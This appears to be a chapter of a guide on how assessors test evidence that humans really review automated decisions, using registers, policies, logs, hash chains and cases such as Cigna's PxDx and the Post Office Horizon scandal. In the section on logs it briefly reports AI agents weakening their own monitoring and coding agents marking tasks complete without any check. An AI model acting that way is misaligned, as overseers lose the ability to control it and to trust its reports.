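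A training certificate records that someone finished a course, and readers may infer from it that the person works as the course taught. In the invented case, the course is a 40-minute online module on how to confirm or overturn a recommendation on the case screen. Caseworkers would hold the same certificate whether they read every file or none, so its likelihood ratio for part three is close to 1.

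### What a regulator asks for

The ICO's index of documents for an AI audit lists about 90 items. Many are rules, such as policies on access control and data retention, but others would show whether the rules had any effect. Examples are the breach log, evidence of how the organisation decided on trade-offs, and minutes of discussions and actions on privacy at several levels of the business, including senior management.

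The index often lists both a plan and its result. For example, it includes penetration test plans and reports, and its last two items are a human review testing plan and human review testing reports. The reports show that someone carried out the tests of reviewers that the plan only proposed. Training materials are a separate item, so a course for reviewers does not replace a test of them.

The benefits agency has no such report. It has never tested its caseworkers' reviews, for instance by slipping deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue. This suggests that the agency doesn't know how good the reviews are, whatever its website says, though it doesn't show that they are poor.

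### Systems missing from a register

An AI register lists the AI systems that an organisation or government uses. Its most serious failure is leaving systems out, which is hard to detect from the register alone.

A 2023 California law requires the California Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems", which assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about housing, employment or criminal justice. For *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department surveyed 204 state agencies. It received 198 replies, none of which reported a high-risk system.

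The news organisation CalMatters (2025) compared this result with what was already public. The corrections department used a program called COMPAS to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. The employment department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over Christmas 2020, after software from Thomson Reuters scored their claims for fraud. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The inventory covered only systems in use within the past year, so the 2020 episode did not by itself contradict it, and the employment department refused to tell reporters whether it still used the software. The use of COMPAS was harder to reconcile with the inventory. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that the technology department relied on what agencies reported and left them to interpret the law.

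The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use, including COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters software. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The answer of "none" was therefore wrong under the state's own later reading of the law. The 97% response rate did not guard against this error, because it measured only how many agencies replied.

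An official could honestly believe that a score does not "assist" a decision if the counsellor is free to ignore it, and so leave the system out of the register. When the organisations that fill in a register also decide what belongs in it, a report of no systems is weak evidence that none are in use.

### What Canada's register leaves out about people

A register can list a system and still omit what an assessor most needs to know about it. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 federal institutions. They counted the entries by characteristics such as user, status and vendor, then coded the written descriptions under three headings: the algorithm's part in decisions, the bureaucratic process around it, and staff discretion. One author did the initial coding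 and all four discussed and revised it, but they did not calculate agreement between separate coders. They also treated gaps in the descriptions as findings.

About 86% of the systems on the register were intended for government employees rather than the public. The paper's abstract describes these as "deployed internally", which slightly overstates their status, because only 39% of the systems on the register were in production and 44% were still in development.

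Because so many systems are meant for staff, much depends on how staff treat the output, which the entries rarely explain. For example, the Canada Border Services Agency uses Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. It is unclear from the entry whether an officer may ignore a flag or must act on it. Entries also seldom mention how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures.

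Das and colleagues acknowledge that they read the register and did not visit the departments, so the border agency may well have a thick manual on Fuzzy Search that they did not see. None of the fields that the paper lists is for human review, so the lack of information about it may be due more to the form's design than to the people who filled it in. An assessor who finds a human review field left blank should ask the department why, but if the form has no such field, the missing information is not evidence about the department's reviews.

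### Why a missing disclosure is ambiguous

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes an early search for these disclosures. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

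It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, but the search could not show this. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has had an audit and decided not to publish the result.
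- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It has published the material somewhere hard to find.

The third reason matters a lot because of how the city defined the tools. The law applies if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider cannot tell a breach from an exemption.

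The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. An impact ratio compares the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for a baseline group, and in the United States a ratio below 0.8 tends to raise questions about discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Auditors interviewed for a companion study also described clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. This is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but doesn't prove that they did.

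These findings cover the law's first months. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. Unlike the students, an assessor with access to the employer could quickly rule out several of the seven explanations by reading the software contract and the instructions to recruiters.

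### Documents that are out of date

In spring 2025, one campus of California State University was developing a customised language model to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. The university dropped the project in October. The project first appeared in the June 2026 inventory, correctly marked as discontinued. Anyone who checked the latest published inventory during the trial would not have found it, and a survey limited to current systems would never have recorded it.

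Policies become outdated when the practice they describe changes. Suppose a benefits agency's vendor redesigns the case screen, but the policy still includes a step for opening a tab that no longer exists. Caseworkers will have worked out another routine, which may be better or worse, and the policy is no longer evidence of what they do. Old job titles and screenshots are useful signs that a policy is outdated, and the change log can provide another. If the agency has altered the system six times since it last revised the policy, the assessor can ask whether anyone considered the policy each time.

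### Documents written for the assessor

People write some documents mainly to show to inspectors. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and production records in order to comply with FDA requirements. The FDA treated the company's failure to review these documents as a violation. The company had also skipped process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably does what it should. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

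Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. AI did not cause these problems, and a company can neglect its factory just as easily when a consultant writes its procedures. The FDA did not object to AI drafting as such, but it requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear whatever the AI produces. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

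The letter concerns drug manufacturing, but the same problem applies to policies on AI. A long, detailed procedure used to be modest evidence that someone had thought the work through, because writing one took effort and some knowledge of the workplace. Now an organisation that has never thought about human review can produce 30 competent pages on it in minutes. The likelihood ratio of such a document is therefore closer to 1 than it was.

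An assessor can recover some of the lost evidence by asking the person who signed the procedure to explain a particular choice in it, such as why a second caseworker checks one denial in twenty rather than one in five. A person's changes to the draft also help, as they do with AI-drafted reasons for a denial. The most useful changes are corrections that only someone familiar with the office would make.

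### Rules that an organisation adopts but does not follow

A policy can be current, specific and sincerely meant, and still have little effect on the work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because regulators, funders and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. These rules often get in the way of daily work, so the organisation keeps them for legitimacy but lets people work differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs.

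Decoupling can happen without deception. At the benefits agency, legislators might insist on human review while applicants complain about delays. Managers could respond to the legislators with a policy and to the applicants with a target for clearing the queue, without deciding that caseworkers should skip the reading.

Canada may provide a real case of a gap between rule and practice. Its federal departments must complete impact assessments for automated decision systems and publish the results, but Das and colleagues cite a study that found publicly available government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. The gap looks very large, although the figure has the same weakness as the New York one. Some of the tools may fall outside the rule, and some departments may have done assessments without publishing them.

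Documents alone can sometimes expose decoupling. Suppose the benefits agency's guidance allows 15 minutes for a review and its budget is based on 600 recommended denials a week, which would take 150 hours to review. If the staffing plan sets aside 50 hours, caseworkers cannot be following the guidance unless they find another 100 hours. The assessor would have good reason to doubt part three before examining any cases. Budgets and staffing plans are useful here because the people who write them are usually thinking about money rather than the assessor.

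### Testing a document

The current version of a policy shows only the current rule, so the assessor also needs every earlier version, with dates and authors, to learn what the rule was during the period under assessment. In the invented case, the policy has contained the same review rule since a month before the system's launch, which solidly supports part one for the whole period. If the rule had first appeared a week after the assessor's letter arrived, it would have supported part one only from then on.

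The order of dates can matter more than the dates themselves. A risk assessment should come before the approval that relies on it, and training before the work it prepares people for. At the benefits agency every caseworker has a certificate, but two of them had already spent a month on the queue when they earned theirs. "All our caseworkers have training" is true today and was false then. And since Winecoff and Bogen are probably right that development history is hard to reconstruct, a complete and tidy account of early decisions that someone wrote two years later needs support from older records. (A date typed on a cover page is only what somebody typed. The document system's own record of when the file was created is separate evidence.)

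A rule is specific if someone could clearly break it, so "we ensure appropriate human oversight" is not specific. In California's 2026 inventory, the entry for the unemployment fraud software states that "All ADS output is human reviewed", which is as vague as the benefits agency's claim. The entry for a parole tool is more specific. Parole agents can depart from the tool's recommended response to a violation, but they must then identify the "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors behind the decision. An assessor could sample these departures and check for the factors. The entry mentions no such duty for agents who *agree* with the tool, so their records may not show whether they considered the recommendation carefully.

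Registers need *two-way tracing*. The assessor picks entries from the register and checks that each system exists and works as described, which finds false or stale entries. The assessor also picks running systems and checks that each one is in the register, which finds omissions. Similarly, an assessor looking for skipped reviews starts from the denial letters because a skipped review may not appear in the review log.

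California's technology department mostly checked the systems that agencies had reported rather than looking for unreported ones. KPBS reports that the department credited its longer list in 2026 to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. But the follow-up described in the inventory was with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Ten had done so at first, and six of them then withdrew their entries. Agencies that reported nothing had a chance to add a system later, but the inventory mentions no interviews with them. Such checks are good at removing wrong entries but likely to miss systems that were never reported. New York City has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report their own AI tools, and it still has no complete inventory of them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

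To trace backwards, the assessor needs a list made by someone other than the register's compilers. Several items in the ICO's index would work, including the contracts log, the software asset register and the list of outside data processors. Invoices and the programs open on caseworkers' screens also help. These sources provide candidates, not proof. As Porat pointed out to CalMatters, a contract doesn't show whether or how an agency uses what it bought. Systems can also be hard to find by name. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook on the Canadian register, although other researchers had documented its role in processing visa and permit applications. The immigration department may have left it out or listed it under another name, and only the department can say which.

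### When the documents are not enough

The EU's AI Act provides for testing when documents are not enough. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems. If this documentation is insufficient to establish whether the law on those rights has been breached, the body can send a reasoned request for technical testing to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Under the wording adopted in 2024, reproduced on the web page *Art 77*, that authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked for it.

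The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and kept the Article 77 mechanism. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls the mechanism important and explains that the law needed to clarify which bodies can use it and how they cooperate with market surveillance authorities. According to the European Parliament's summary, the amendments also postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. Until then, providers need not produce much of the documentation that Article 77 covers, so it will probably see little use.

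Most assessors have no such power, but they can still follow the requirement to give reasons by identifying exactly what the documents leave unresolved before they ask for a test. At the benefits agency, a technical test could show how often the model wrongly recommends a denial. Assessors would need other evidence to find out whether caseworkers open the file before they agree with the recommendation, because the test, the policy and the certificates can't show this.

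## Logs and other system-generated evidence

The benefits agency's software records events that policies and certificates do not, such as when a caseworker opened an application and when the denial letter went out. In the invented case, the assessor asks for these logs and receives an extract covering 10,000 recommended denials. Each has a caseworker's sign-off, but the median review took 14 seconds, and caseworkers overruled the model 40 times.

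The assessor has so far seen only the last of the steps that produced each figure. It is therefore too early for a manager to present the figures as full compliance, or for a refused applicant's lawyer to present them as proof of a sham.

### From an event to a report

In one denial from the extract, a caseworker opens an application at 10:02:10 and clicks "confirm" at 10:02:24. The case system *captures* these two events by writing a row with the application number, the caseworker's user name and the times, and a database *stores* the row. Months later, an analyst writes a *query* that selects the rows for the period, and a *report* summarises 10,000 of them as "100% reviewed, median 14 seconds".

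Software records only the events that someone programmed it to record. If the case system logs the opening of the application but not of the attached payslip, no later analysis can show whether the caseworker looked at the payslip. The timing of the log entry also matters. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined the logs of 45 working sessions with AI coding agents. Of 3,548 file changes that the agents requested, 40 never succeeded, so a logger that wrote its entry at the time of the request would have shown all 40 as done. Those 40 are 1.1% of the requested changes, and the same share of the agency's denials would be about 110 people.

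Timestamps can also be unreliable, often for mundane reasons. Suppose the case system uses universal time and the letter system uses local summer time, which is an hour ahead. A review logged at 9:50 seems to come 20 minutes before a letter logged at 10:10, but the letter went out 40 minutes before the review.

Records disappear when a retention period ends or new data overwrites old. Some tools for monitoring coding agents read back only the last two mebibytes of a session's history, and Khan and Kumar K S found that 48.1% of their transcript data lay beyond that limit. Faults can also cause losses. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug at the courts service for England and Wales that caused evidence to be lost, be overwritten or only appear lost. An assessor should be most wary of losses that affect some kinds of record more than others. If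 the agency's database deletes reopened cases early, the remaining cases will look better than the full set did.

The query is the step assessors most often fail to check, and it can produce a perfect score by itself. An analyst who wants to exclude unfinished cases might inadvertently cause this by selecting only the rows where the reviewer field is not empty. Every selected case then has a reviewer, so the report shows 100% regardless of how many cases in the queue had none.

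The choice of summary statistic can also hide how short most reviews were. The agency's median of 14 seconds means that half the reviews took 14 seconds or less. Suppose 9,000 reviews took 14 seconds each and caseworkers left the other 1,000 applications open for an hour while they went to lunch. The mean would be just over six minutes. The agency could truthfully publish an average review time of six minutes, although nine in ten reviews took 14 seconds. The assessor should ask for the whole distribution, which takes the analyst no more effort to produce than the average.

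### What a click records

Even a flawless log entry shows only that someone using a caseworker's account clicked "confirm" at 10:02:24. An assessor who concludes from this that a caseworker reviewed the case is assuming that the account's owner was at the keyboard, that the relevant documents were on the screen, that the caseworker read them, and that a different decision was still possible. The log is fairly good evidence that the account's owner was at the keyboard, but hardly any evidence that the caseworker read the documents or could still have decided differently.

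Software agents produce the same gap when they mark their own work as finished. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files. For 186 of them, or 57.8%, the log contained no test or other check between the edit and the "completed" mark. The work may well have been fine. The mark just wasn't evidence of it. (The researchers sorted the checks with an automatic classifier that made some errors, and 45 sessions is a small sample, so the exact percentage won't carry over to other workplaces.)

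A review logged at 14 seconds may still be genuine. An application declaring twice the permitted income needs little study, and the caseworker might have read the file in another program first. The assessor can learn more by comparing review times across types of case. If caseworkers read the files, an application with three jobs and a disputed tenancy should take much longer than one with a single disqualifying figure. If both take 14 seconds, it is hard to argue that caseworkers are reading the files during the logged review. The log can't show whether they read the documents elsewhere, but observing a caseworker for an afternoon might.

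### The 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known dispute over the meaning of a logged review concerns Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Software checks each billed test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Claims that don't match go to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to decide claims. According to internal documents seen by the reporters, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

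The article doesn't explain how the documents arrived at 1.2 seconds, and when a doctor signs 50 denials at once, the time per case is only an average. The number of denials allows a rough check without timing data. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than ten seconds per claim. The count is also uncertain, because it comes from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx" and the reporters relied on former Cigna doctors to explain that the column meant denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

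Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied in July that PxDx was simple code-matching software, with no AI or algorithm, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. On a separate fact page, the company said it automatically paid 94% of the claims subject to the process and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. The trade publication Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, summarised the company's position: physicians reviewed claims individually and were sent no more than 50 at a time.

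These percentages are consistent with the reporters' count. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx processed about five million claims in those two months. But the accusation was about what doctors did with the claims the software flagged, and a high rate of automatic payment does not show that.

Cigna members sued in California in July 2023. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approved a denial. The two sides therefore disagree about both how long a review took and what counts as one. Checking two codes against a policy might take a few seconds, but reading a patient's history would take longer.

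The judge considered the second disagreement first. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court dismissed the members' claim for the unpaid benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. It made no finding about how the doctors had worked, because at that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

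The case has not yet reached such a finding. When the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) was filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and two named plaintiffs remained. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut.

An assessor can avoid some of this trouble by asking the benefits agency to define "review" before anyone looks at the times. Otherwise managers can choose a definition that a 14-second check would meet.

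### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

A record can also be clear but false. Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, showed cash shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely.

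The presumption that a computer was operating correctly made these prosecutions easier. Courts in England and Wales apply it unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the side relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. PROBabLE Futures' *Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025) compares the two rules. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the change to an Act of 1999, the year Horizon was introduced.

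The presumption is right about most computers most of the time, but when it is wrong, the evidence usually belongs to whoever runs the computer. A sub-postmaster could see an inexplicable figure on a screen but not the supplier's fault reports, and without them had little with which to challenge the figure.

The ministry called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, and that call has closed. After the Horizon inquiry published the first volume of its final report that July, Solicitors Journal still described the presumption as current law and urged reform. Anyone who relies on the rule in a particular case should check for later changes.

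An assessor does not have to apply the presumption and shouldn't. At the agency, it is sensible to start by requesting the list of known faults in the case system, the support tickets caseworkers have filed about it, and the names of everyone who can edit or delete a log entry, including the vendor's staff. If the agency says there have never been any faults, the assessor has reason to test the system more.

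### When a record is missing

If the extract contains a denial but no row showing that anyone opened the file, someone may still have opened it. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) states that "a missing record is not a record of absence". The row may be missing because nobody opened the file, or because the software failed to capture the event, the database deleted the row or the query left it out.

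Han studies teams of AI agents that pass information to one another, but the method applies to any log. The assessor considers every course of events that could have produced exactly these records. If the control failed in all of them, the records support a finding of failure. If it failed in none, they rule failure out. If it failed in some and worked in others, the finding is "unknown". Removing records can therefore change a finding to "unknown" but can never reverse it. If an assessor's conclusion changes from "reviewed" to "not reviewed" when a month of logs is lost, the assessor has made a mistake.

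A missing log entry is evidence that an event did not happen when the assessor has good reason to think the log is complete for that kind of event. In the Cigna case, a medical officer of the company swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and that no such letters existed for three of the plaintiffs. The court accepted that PxDx had not been used on their claims and removed them from the part of the case about PxDx. This conclusion depended on the defendant's own statement that every denial produces a letter. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they lost the point in court because they produced no evidence. An assessor could have tested the statement by taking claims known to have gone through PxDx and looking for their letters.

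Han's experiments also show why good results cannot substitute for missing log records. In one set, Han deliberately broke a rule for admitting evidence in 72 runs, and the agents still reached the correct answer in 43 of them. Similarly, a correct denial is poor evidence that someone reviewed it. Assessors who give the logs to a language model also risk getting overconfident conclusions. When the prompt was generic, a model's conclusions were often more certain than the records justified, but prompts that specified what would count as proof largely prevented this with the same records.

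### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Software can calculate a model's accuracy only by comparing its outputs with the true outcomes, which may take months to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait a *blind period*. For example, a bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, perhaps weeks later, and until then its accuracy figure covers only earlier payments. The same delay affects the accuracy dashboards that many organisations point to when people doubt their human review.

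Organisations often monitor the model's inputs in the meantime. If applications start to look different, the model may no longer suit them. This catches one kind of *drift*, meaning a change since the model was built or last checked. It misses the kind in which the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. For example, if the government raises the income limit for the housing allowance and nobody updates the benefits agency's model, applications may look the same as before even though some of the recommended denials are now wrong.

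Solozobov proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how far the available evidence can still support a decision about the model:

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

C is completeness, the share of recent decisions whose outcomes have arrived. F is freshness, which decays exponentially as the latest confirmed outcomes age. R is reliability, which falls when the link between inputs and outcomes changes. P is how well the evidence represents current cases. Solozobov chose the weights for fraud detection. The multiplier A equals 1 while C and R stay above set minimums, and shrinks in proportion when either falls below its minimum.

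For example, suppose outcomes have arrived for 30% of decisions, the minimum is 60%, F is 0.5, and R and P are both 0.9. The part in brackets comes to 0.66. C is only half its minimum, so A is 0.5 and the score is 0.33. The multiplier lowers the score because excellent data about the inputs should not make up for not knowing how the decisions turned out.

Solozobov tested the approach on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days and introducing drift artificially. The indirect signals detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the link between inputs and fraud changed, which no method that looks at inputs alone could detect. By day 60 the score had fallen to 0.242 under this hidden drift. Even with no drift it had fallen to 0.418, below the 0.5 that the paper treats as a minimum. These numbers depend on the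 chosen weights and thresholds, and an organisation would have to set its own. The score is also hard to use live, because R drops when hidden drift occurs but nobody can observe the drop without outcomes.

Some decisions are never reviewed, so the logs don't record whether they were correct. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If a hypothetical insurer denies 10,000 claims, receives 500 appeals and loses 200 of them, a dashboard that counts every unchallenged denial as correct will show 98% accuracy, although 40% of the appealed denials were wrong. The error rate for all 10,000 could in principle be anywhere from 2% to 97%, because nobody has checked the other 9,500. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the true rate is likely to be below 40%, but the logs don't show how far below.

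The agency's 40 overruled denials also don't show how many of the model's errors caseworkers missed. Caseworkers agreed with the model 99.6% of the time, but that rate doesn't measure its accuracy. The 40 reversals would have corrected at most 80% of the model's wrong recommendations if it had made 50, but at most 4% if it had made 1,000. The assessor needs someone to carefully re-decide a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed.

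### Testing the records

Financial auditors have long had to rely on reports from their clients' own computers. AS 1105, the audit evidence standard issued by the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. Auditors must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. A later amendment, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, requires them to understand the source of any information that the company received electronically from outside and passed on, and to check whether the company could have changed it. At the agency, these checks would apply to the vendor's monthly performance figures if they reached the assessor through the agency's managers.

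The assessor can test whether the extract is complete by comparing its total with one from a second system. The cases in the extract should have produced 9,960 denial letters, because caseworkers overruled 40 of the 10,000 recommendations. If the printing contractor's invoices listed 10,090 letters, the assessor would have to account for the other 130. Some might be reprints, but others might be denials that never entered the review queue. The test works only if the two totals have no common source, such as the case database.

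Recreating the report tests the query and the arithmetic. The assessor asks for the raw rows and the exact query the analyst used, writes a new query from scratch, and compares the results. Watching the analyst extract the rows helps, since several people could have handled an emailed spreadsheet. If the analyst's query dropped rows with no reviewer, the raw data would contain cases missing from the report.

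The assessor can test whether the log records events accurately only by using events known from another source. The assessor can sit beside a caseworker, note on paper when each file opens and each decision goes through, and look for those events in the log a week later. The assessor can also put a test application through the system and have a caseworker confirm the denial without opening anything. If the log then shows a normal review, it can record reviews that did not happen, a fault that reading more rows would not reveal. The assessor should also trace a few dozen real denial letters back to the log.

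None of these checks takes long. Reconciling the totals is perhaps the best first step, because it takes little effort and the more detailed tests are premature if the totals do not match.

### What a hash chain proves

Someone could still alter the log later. A *hash chain* makes this detectable. A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character gives a completely different code. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. If someone later changes entry 500, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. Khan and Kumar K S built such a log for coding agents. It detected tampering, and their program could check about 126,000 entries a second, so checking the agency's 10,000 reviews would take a fraction of a second.

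The chain alone does not reveal tampering by someone who controls the whole log. That person can change entry 500 and recalculate everything after it, which produces a new chain with no visible fault, or delete the most recent entries, which leaves a valid, shorter chain. To make such changes detectable, the organisation has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If the agency had sent its assessor a hash every Friday, the assessor could show that nobody had since altered any entry up to the last of those Fridays.

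A hash chain does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the case system had automatically filled in 10,000 "reviewed" entries, the chain would preserve them unchanged, just as it would have preserved Horizon's false shortfalls. A hash chain also does not show that the log is complete, because an event that the software never captured leaves no gap in the chain.

When an AI system can act on its own, its logs need protection from the system as well as from staff. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring. Organisations should therefore keep logs where the AI system cannot change them or turn off logging.

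Recording more in a log also makes it harder to protect. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of their 45 sessions. Their own log therefore leaves out the content of messages and files. This makes it much safer to keep and share, but an assessor can see only that an agent changed a file and when, not what it wrote. The agency faces a similar choice with applicants' financial details. It could log which documents a caseworker opened without copying their contents.

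### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

In the EU, some of these records will become compulsory. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Act's high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so these duties would normally apply to an agency like the invented one. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the agency's.

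Six months is short compared with the time disputes take to develop. One of the Cigna plaintiffs received a denial in February 2018 and sued in July 2023. An organisation that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the relevant entries almost five years before the case began. Assessors who review a system once a year would also have logs for only half of that year.

The Act is also fairly vague about what a log must contain. Article 12 lists minimum contents, including the identity of the people who verified the results, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, the log must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. A benefits agency could plausibly meet that standard without recording whether a caseworker opened the payslip.

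The organisation therefore largely decides what to log, and it has to decide early because it cannot add missing events to the log later. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, suggest asking, for each rule, whether logs, traces or signatures could later show that the system had followed it. For the agency's claim, that would mean logging each document a caseworker opens, recording the model's recommendation separately from the caseworker's decision, and keeping these records until the appeal period ends.

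## How people work with the system, as evidence

The benefits agency's logs gave a median review time of 14 seconds, but they could not show whether caseworkers had read the documents elsewhere. An assessor has to watch caseworkers at work to find out. In the invented case, the assessor spends three days beside 12 caseworkers, who handle 180 files at a median of four minutes each.

The 12 caseworkers spent four minutes on a file while someone sat next to them, about 17 times the logged review time. They may have taken more care because they were being watched, or they may do most of their reading before the logged review begins. So far, the assessor knows only that these caseworkers can spend four minutes on a file when observed.

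### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, the job as managers and rule-writers picture it, from *work as done*, the job as people actually do it. The two differ in almost every workplace, and the difference isn't always a fault, since no procedure can foresee every case. One caseworker might catch errors by phoning applicants about missing payslips, a step that isn't in the policy. Another might confirm similar-looking denials in batches. An assessor who only checked whether they followed the steps in the policy would mark both down.

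The gap can result from decoupling, but it can also arise when managers fully believe in the rule and haven't sat with their staff for years. It helps if, before the first visit, the assessor asks a manager to describe a review step by step and writes down the answer. The assessor can then ask caseworkers about each point where their work differs from that description.

### Five methods

Besides re-performing past decisions, an assessor can study practice in five main ways.

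| Method | What the assessor does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Follows one real case from application to letter while a caseworker opens each screen | Which steps exist, and what the caseworker can see | It covers one case, usually a tidy one |
| Shadowing | Sits with staff during ordinary work | Pace, interruptions and shortcuts | People may work differently when someone watches |
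| Interview | Asks staff how they handle cases | Reasons, doubts and events on other days | Staff forget, or repeat the policy |
| Simulation | Gives staff prepared cases in a copy of the system, and tells them so | Whether they *can* catch an error | They may try harder than usual |
| Planted test case | Puts invented cases with known errors into the ordinary queue | Whether they *do* catch errors in ordinary work | It is hard to do safely, and staff may recognise the cases |

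The assessor spent the three days at the agency shadowing caseworkers, so the visit mainly provides evidence about part three of the agency's claim, that caseworkers examine the cases. It provides much less evidence about part four, that the review catches errors, because the assessor doesn't know which of the 180 recommendations were wrong.

### How practitioners describe their own systems

Interviews require the fewest resources of the five methods, and some research on AI governance relies entirely on them. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) used interviews to build Fabric, a public repository of 20 AI use cases that organisations were actively using. They interviewed practitioners who helped to develop, deploy or maintain the systems. In each interview of about 45 minutes, the researchers and the practitioner drew a diagram of the workflow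 together. The practitioner later approved a written summary.

Drawing the diagram was useful because some practitioners realised only midway through the interview that their system contained several models. One of these systems assesses the physical condition of people over 65 from a video of them exercising. A physiotherapist checks the animation of the person's movements that the first model produces, but nobody checks the risk report that the second model produces and the person receives. It would therefore be true but misleading to say that "a physiotherapist reviews the AI's output".

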